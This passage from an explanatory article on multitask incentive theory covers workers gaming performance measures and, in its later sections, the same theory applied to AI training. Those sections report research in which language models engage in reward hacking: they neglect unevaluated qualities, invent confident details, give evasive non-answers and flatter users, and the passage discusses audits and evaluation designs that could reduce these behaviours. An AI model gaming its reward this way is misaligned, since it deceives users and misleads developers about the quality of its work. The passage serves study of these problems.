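According to Holmström, the people responsible in both scandals said they had felt excessive pressure to perform. The pay rate in the model should therefore reflect everything workers stand to gain or lose based on the measure, including their jobs. An employer that pays small bonuses but often threatens to fire people may be creating very strong incentives.

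Even profit can be manipulated. Gibbons quotes an account of the American retailer Sears, which paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to close the business statewide. The repairs were profitable when the mechanics did them, but the measure left out the harm to customers and what it would later cost the company.

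### Adding another measure

A second measure can help the principal separate real work from manipulation. Feltham and Xie (1994), on whose paper Thiele builds, call a measure *congruent* when the weight it gives each task is proportional to the task's value. With one incongruent measure, changing the pay rate changes how much the agent does but not how the agent divides effort among the tasks. With several measures, the principal can change that division too, provided the measures respond to the tasks differently. Adding a second test doesn't help with this if a teacher can alter its results as easily as those of the first.

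Suppose a bank can count new accounts exactly and has a noisy estimate of how many were opened without the customer asking. In Holmström's example with independent activities, let the agent's risk aversion times the variance of the estimate be 1. The best contract then pays two thirds for each account and deducts one third for each suspect one. The agent does two thirds of a unit of real work and one third of a unit of manipulation, and the surplus is 0.333, compared with 0.25 without the estimate.

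The bank could eliminate manipulation by deducting as much for each suspect account as it pays for a new one. But honest employees would then lose money whenever the estimate was wrong, and the bank would have to compensate them for that risk. The most it could achieve this way is 0.25, the same as with no second measure. Unless the estimate is perfect, the bank does better by tolerating some manipulation, though it should tolerate less as the estimate becomes more accurate.

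Thiele shows that a principal with at least as many sufficiently different measures as there are tasks can always induce the ideal proportions. But doing so is best only if the errors in the measures have a particular pattern, which few employers could expect.

The deduction also works when the second activity is partly useful. If the firm could count log entries exactly, it could pay the technician 1 for each unit of the combined measure and deduct 1 for each entry. Entries would then add nothing to the technician's pay, so the technician would write only as many as made the repairs easier. The surplus would be 0.667, compared with 0.5 under a ban.

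### Which kinds of effort a scoring rule can induce

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study a related problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, such as test and homework marks. The evaluator sees only the features and chooses a rule for scoring them, in which better features earn a better score.

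They find that a rule can induce a given mix of activities only if no other mix would produce features at least as good with less effort. If such a mix exists, the agent can switch to it and use the effort saved to raise the score further, so no rule will work, however complicated. If none exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to a student's exam mark and 3 to the homework mark. An hour spent cheating adds 5 points to the exam mark, and an hour spent copying adds 6 points to the homework mark. If only one mark counted, the student would take the shortcut for that mark. But matching an hour of study on both marks would take 36 minutes of cheating and 30 minutes of copying, 66 minutes in total. A teacher can therefore get the student to study by counting both marks. With a weight of 1.2 on the exam and 1 on homework, an hour of study adds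 6.6 to the overall score, and an hour of either shortcut adds 6.

Now suppose an hour of cheating adds 9 points to the exam mark. The student can match an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 30 minutes of copying, with 10 minutes left over, so no choice of weights can make study worthwhile. The teacher would have to make cheating harder, for example by supervising the exam, or find another feature that study improves and the shortcuts don't.

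In the first case, adding a second measure works even though students can manipulate it too. Studying becomes the better choice because it raises both marks, while each shortcut raises only one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is harsher than Holmström's because every hour is equally burdensome to the agent. With a single measure, the agent stops doing real work entirely if another activity raises the measure even slightly faster. In Holmström's example, manipulation becomes harder as the agent does more of it, so the agent always does some real work. A banker who can open false accounts all day with little effort is closer to Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent, while one who soon runs out of plausible customers is closer to Holmström's.

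### Keeping the weights uncertain

Another response to gaming is to hide the weights on the measures. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer quote him in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018) and describe what happened when *U.S. News* published the formula for its law school rankings. Some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

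Ederer and colleagues model an agent who does two tasks and finds one λ times as hard as the other, but the principal doesn't know which. The tasks compete directly for the agent's effort, and the principal wants a balance between them. To get the agent to do the harder task as well, the principal must pay λ times as much for it. But an agent of the opposite type finds that task easier, and would choose the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed linear contracts can induce both types to work on both tasks.

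A random choice of weights can. In the simplest version, the principal announces that a coin toss, after the work is done, will decide which task earns the rate α, and that the other will earn nothing. An agent who has concentrated on one task may then get very little. A risk-averse agent can insure against this by working on both. If e is effort on the easier task and e′ effort on the harder one, and the agent does some of each, then

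e + λe′ = α/(1 + λ)

e − e′ = ln λ/(rα)

The gap between the two efforts shrinks when the agent is more risk-averse, the stakes are higher, or the agent's preference between the tasks is weaker. An agent who doesn't mind risk ignores the coin and does only the easier task.

For example, let λ be 1.25, r be 4 and α be 1. The agent puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. If the principal's benefit gives the smaller effort three times the weight of the larger, and the measures have almost no error, the principal gets 0.086 from this contract, compared with 0.046 from the best menu of fixed contracts. A principal who knew the agent's type could get 0.099.

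The agent bears risk from both the coin toss and measurement error. The coin toss adds little risk in this example, because the agent has nearly balanced the efforts. Measurement error adds more, because the principal has to put a high rate on one measure instead of a lower rate on both, so the errors no longer partly cancel out. For the same total effort, the risk premium for measurement error is about two and a half times as high as with equal, known rates. With an error variance of 0.01, the principal's gain falls by 0.020 under the random contract and by 0.002 under the best fixed menu.

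Random weights are therefore most useful when agents are quite risk-averse and only weakly prefer one task to the other, the principal cares a great deal about balance, and the measures have small or highly correlated errors. A fixed contract is better if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, or if the agent's preference is stronger than the principal's need for balance. This comparison covers only contracts that are linear once the weights are known. A complicated nonlinear contract could in principle do better than random weights, but agents might not understand it.

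Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014), in an earlier version of the paper, also let the principal choose the weights after seeing the results. If the agent concentrates on one task, the principal then becomes more likely to pay mainly for the other, which gives the agent a further reason to balance effort between them. Letting the principal choose imposes less risk than a coin toss, though still more than a fixed contract.

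Both tasks in this model have value, and random weights keep the agent from gaming the contract by neglecting one of them. They would probably do less against manipulation that raises every measure, because the agent wouldn't need to know which measure will count. For example, a teacher might be able to alter the answer sheets for any test.

### Finding out what the incentive buys

A designer can use the following checks before and after introducing a payment:

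1. List every way to raise the measure, including dishonest ones, and estimate how much an hour of each would add. Experienced workers will probably know more of these than the designer does. If some mix of shortcuts matches the real work on every measure in less time, changing the weights will not be enough.
2. For each activity with no value of its own, ask whether the real work would take longer without it. If nobody knows, stop the activity for a randomly chosen group and see whether their real results suffer.
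3. Estimate how much value the principal gains for each unit by which the measure rises, using something the agents can't influence in the same way, such as a call to a sample of new customers. Collect this evidence while the payment is in force, and subtract the cost of any harm. This gain takes the place of B₁ + ρB₂ in the earlier formula for setting pay after a trial. In Holmström's example it is ½, and so is the best rate when the measure has no error.
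4. See whether the gains last. Students who have learned more should still do better the following year, and genuine customers should still be using their accounts.
5. Repeat these checks whenever the rate or the target goes up, since manipulation may begin only when the reward is large enough.

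## Use of the model in training AI systems

Developers train many AI systems through reinforcement learning, in which they score each system's outputs and adjust the system to earn higher scores. The score may come from a test, a human rater or a *reward model*, another AI system trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Like a pay formula, the score usually covers only part of what the developer wants, so several researchers have applied Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI training.

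### How the terms carry over

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing a reward to writing a contract. The developer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the reward signal is the measure. They point out that what looks like one task is often several. A robot sent to get coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. They conclude that developers may need to weaken the reward for speed, or even leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

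Rewarding a self-driving car less for speed makes sense if speed and consideration for other drivers are substitutes. But learning to predict what other drivers will do could make the car both faster and more considerate. The two would then be complements, which would strengthen the case for rewarding speed.

The cost of effort has no exact counterpart, because a trained system doesn't get tired. One candidate is limited computation, since a system that spends more of it on one part of an answer has less for the rest. Another is the penalty developers often add during training, which grows as the system's outputs move away from those it produced before this stage. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats a language model as the agent and uses a similar term to limit its response to the reward. If the penalty is treated as the cost of effort, the system's original behaviour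 corresponds to the effort a worker supplies for a fixed wage, and a stronger reward produces a larger departure from it.

Other parts of the model don't carry over. The system receives no wage, cannot take another job and does not need compensation for risk. With no risk premium, equation (7) reduces to its numerator, as it did for a perfect measure:

α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = B₁ + ρB₂

Here α is the weight on the measured quality in the reward.

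Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that workers have their own goals, whereas the developer sets the goals of an AI system. A conflict with the AI system arises only because the reward differs from what the developer wants.

### Why unevaluated qualities get too little effort

The most direct application of the multitask model is by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from five axioms:

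1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. When an agent has several tools, some pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other.

The agent divides its budget among the qualities, and effort on each has diminishing returns. If Bᵢ is the value of quality i to the developer and Rᵢ is its weight in the reward, the agent behaves as if the quality were worth

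λRᵢ + (1 − λ)Bᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)Bᵢ if it does not

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the developer's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

A proof by contradiction shows that unevaluated qualities get too little effort. The agent divides its effort budget so that the last unit is worth the same to it on every quality. Suppose an unevaluated quality got more effort than the developer would choose. Because the agent undervalues this quality more than any evaluated one, it would have to give every evaluated quality more effort than the developer would choose too. The total would then exceed the budget.

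Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" to mean this neglect, but others use the term more broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, distinguishes neglecting unmeasured qualities from exploiting a flawed reward model, gaming visible tests and tampering with the test environment. The proof covers only neglect. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would spend part of its budget on making its work harder to evaluate.

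### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang's *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a quality divided by its value to the developer:

Dᵢ = λRᵢ/Bᵢ + 1 − λ if the evaluation covers it

Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it does not

A developer can estimate Rᵢ before deployment by changing a quality slightly and seeing how the reward changes, and can ask experts or users about Bᵢ. For example, if raters have trouble telling a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, the reward puts too much weight on pleasing the user, and the index predicts sycophancy, where the system tells users what they want to hear.

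With a fixed effort budget, whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the indices of the other qualities. Wang and Huang state that an evaluated quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, but this can fail. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort on it, and the budget is 1. The evaluation covers only one of them, with a reward weight of 0.8, and λ is 0.5. The evaluated quality then has an index of 0.9, so by their rule it would get too little effort. But the other quality's index is only 0.5, so the agent puts 0.76 of the budget into the evaluated one, more than the ideal half.

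The ranking is more reliable. Among equally valuable qualities that respond to effort in the same way, those with a higher index get more effort. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates a simpler index from how well a set of tests covers each quality. A quality that no test covers scores 1, the highest risk. Neither index allows for the possibility that work on one quality improves another.

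### Do more tools make the problem worse?

If every pair of tools creates one new quality, an agent with 10 tools has 55 qualities to get right and an agent with 100 tools has 5,050. Wang and Huang argue that few developers can expand their evaluations this quickly. If the effort put into evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the evaluated share of qualities falls towards zero.

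They conclude that the distortion must keep growing as coverage falls, but their proof shows only that a distortion exists. The table below tests the claim for an evaluation that covers five qualities per tool. It assumes that all qualities are equally valuable, that each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the reward weights are correct for the covered qualities.

| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Value lost at λ = 0.5 | Value lost at λ = 1 |
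|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 9.9% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 90% |

As the evaluation covers a smaller share of the qualities, an agent driven only by the reward loses more and more of the attainable value. But if λ is below 1, the percentage lost eventually shrinks, because the few evaluated qualities can't draw much effort away from the rest. At λ = 0.5, the loss is greatest when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, so extending the evaluation from a tenth to a third would raise the loss from 3.5% to 5.7%.

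Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a developer could score the whole result at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, leaving almost all of the qualities uncontrolled. But a single score can reflect many qualities. If it equalled the total value to the developer, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort ideally, though such a score is difficult to find.

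They also claim that wider evaluation and a lower λ are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. But the inequality they give implies that wider evaluation helps most when λ is high, which makes the two substitutes. At λ = 0, the agent already pursues the developer's goals, so evaluating more qualities adds nothing.

### What a fixed budget assumes

In Wang and Huang's main model, effort on one quality doesn't improve any other, and total effort is fixed. More effort on one quality therefore leaves less for the others, much as with prompt and careful work for the home contractor. Because the model assumes that qualities are substitutes, it can't show that they are substitutes in an AI system's work.

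Wang and Huang acknowledge that the same reasoning effort might improve both accuracy and coherence. They argue that this would weaken the distortion but not remove it, as long as some unevaluated qualities aren't perfectly correlated with the evaluated ones.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to divide between two efforts, e₁ and e₂. The measured quality is √e₁, and the unmeasured one is √e₂ + k√e₁, where k is the carry-over from measured work. The developer values both equally, so the total value is

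(1 + k)√e₁ + √e₂

An agent driven only by the measure sets e₁ = 1 and produces a value of 1 + k. The maximum possible value is √((1 + k)² + 1). The developer loses 29% of the attainable value without carry-over (k = 0), 17% at k = 0.5, and 5% at k = 2.

Carry-over reduces the loss, but it doesn't necessarily make the two qualities rise together. At k = 0.5, the unmeasured quality falls from 1.06 to 0.5 when an agent shifts from an even split to measured work alone. With a fixed budget, k would have to exceed about 2.4 for this shift to raise the unmeasured quality.

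The result changes if the agent can expand its budget. If it raises e₁ from 0.5 to 1 while keeping e₂ at 0.5, the unmeasured quality rises from 1.06 to 1.21 at k = 0.5. The Indian teachers who held extra classes outside school hours similarly increased their total work. A language model can also do more work, for example by writing longer answers, unless the developer limits it.

### What language models learn from a flawed reward

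Experiments can show what happens to unrewarded qualities in practice. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They paired each with a reward model from either family and ran each of the four combinations three times. They used a separate score from two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality.

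By the end of training, true quality had risen by between 34% and 59% as much as the reward. The researchers call the part of the reward increase with no matching improvement in quality *rent*. In one run, true quality accounted for 93% of the gain in reward after 50 training steps but only 61% after 600, because quality had stopped improving while the reward kept rising. A developer who checked only the early results would have overestimated the value of further training.

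The researchers also tested qualities that neither reward model could check. They asked the models factual questions, as well as questions about studies, towns and other things that don't exist, to see whether they would invent details.

| Language model | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions not answered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
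| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the language models learned to invent them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and the language models learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. This reduced both invented answers and correct ones.

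Accuracy fell in all four combinations, as it would if accuracy and the rewarded qualities were substitutes. But the reward models may have encouraged the errors directly. A model that is rewarded more for not answering will give fewer correct answers, even if accuracy and diligence don't compete for any limited resource.

After training, the models were about as likely as before to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user, although neither reward model penalized this sycophancy. So training doesn't seem to weaken every quality that the reward leaves out. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn the faults a reward encourages, while faults it merely fails to detect persist.

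As answers got longer, their true quality rose slightly for Qwen and fell for Llama, perhaps because Qwen added useful detail and Llama added padding. When the researchers penalized length in the Qwen model trained with the Qwen reward model, its answers beat those from before training 60% of the time, compared with 67% without the penalty. As with the technician's log entries, restricting what looked like padding seems to have harmed the real work.

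With the same pair of models, the researchers tested random audits. An audited answer received its true quality score, minus a fine if its rent was too high. They held constant the product of the audit probability and the fine. Auditing 20% of answers with a small fine raised the win rate to 71%, while auditing 2% with a fine ten times as large left it at 67%.

A risk-averse worker would also need more compensation for rare, heavy fines than for frequent, mild ones. The language model was not risk-averse, but a few heavily penalized answers dominated each round of learning. Noise can therefore harm AI training even without a risk premium.

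### Combining several copies of a model

An employer can protect an unmeasured task by giving it to a different worker. A developer can do something similar by running several copies of a model with different instructions and combining their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of scoring rules to study when this helps. It adds limits on which outputs a model can produce and compares them to the interactions between tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's cost function.

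They prove that combining copies can produce something no single instruction could elicit only if it works in at least one of three ways:

- It removes a side effect that no single copy can avoid. If every useful answer contains some error, but different copies make different errors, keeping only what they agree on can leave the useful part.
- It brings together qualities that no single instruction would produce together. A reward for both might lead one copy to choose a third activity that scores fairly well on each.
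- It exploits a limit on the model's outputs. Suppose the model can't produce an unwanted quality without also producing a wanted one. A reward for the unwanted quality then brings some of the wanted one with it, and combining the copies can remove the part that nobody wants.

They illustrated all three by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. In one test, they wanted a mix of complexity theory and macroeconomics, but could use only the broader terms "computer science theory" and "economics" in the instructions. Combining two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest result from a single instruction was 74% complexity theory and 0% macroeconomics. When they named the narrower topics, a single instruction produced a list split about evenly between the two, so in this case the obstacle was the restricted wording, not a conflict between the topics.

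In another test, the goal was to get papers on blockchain with as little as possible on cryptography or distributed systems. With the best single instruction, 67% of the papers were on blockchain and 39% were on distributed systems (some counted as both). Keeping only the papers that appeared on two lists reduced the share on distributed systems to 22% without reducing the share on blockchain.

Here a wanted and an unwanted quality moved together, probably because many blockchain papers are also about distributed systems. The researchers chose topics to illustrate their theory, and they changed the AI's instructions rather than its training. The results show that splitting a job between copies of the AI can help, but the researchers didn't measure how rewarding one quality in training changes another.

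### Benchmarks as incentives for AI companies

In another application, the agent is the AI company. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, study how a designer should weight the questions in a benchmark, a standard test that companies use to compare their models. Companies may worry that an expensive training run will fail to raise the score, so risk aversion returns. The best weights are

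v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where w is the value to society of improving each question's result, and M describes how the results respond to the weights. If M has an inverse, this is Holmström and Milgrom's general formula with M⁻¹ in place of the matrix of second derivatives. When the same training improves two questions, the corresponding entry in M is positive. For a benchmark of two questions, this is equivalent to a negative C₁₂, so the questions are complements in cost.

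Haupt and colleagues used existing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to estimate the cost of improving performance on each question separately by three kinds of training. They did not estimate the whole of M. Two of the three kinds, training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, used mathematical problems. Yet training on worked examples had the lowest estimated cost for half of the questions, including one about public relations, and reinforcement learning had the lowest for one about Plato.

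This suggests that training on mathematics can improve other abilities, though the models may also have become better at answering in the expected format. The researchers left out questions where results appeared to get worse with more training, so their figures can't show whether gains or losses were more common.

### Has anyone measured complementarity in an AI system?

Nobody seems to have measured complementarity between a rewarded and an unrewarded quality in an AI model. The experiments on rent-seeking come closest, because they tested accuracy separately before and after training. But each reward covered the whole answer, and the researchers did not vary the weight on one quality while keeping the other weights fixed.

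Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and testing the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. This would test their prediction about tools, but extra tools also change what the model can do. A developer could estimate ρ by adapting the trial described for employers and training copies of one model with different weights on a single rewarded quality.

This should be easier than a trial with workers, because the copies start out identical and the developer can repeat the training. The developer should allow the same computation and answer length as in normal use, since a tight limit could force a trade-off between qualities that would otherwise improve together.
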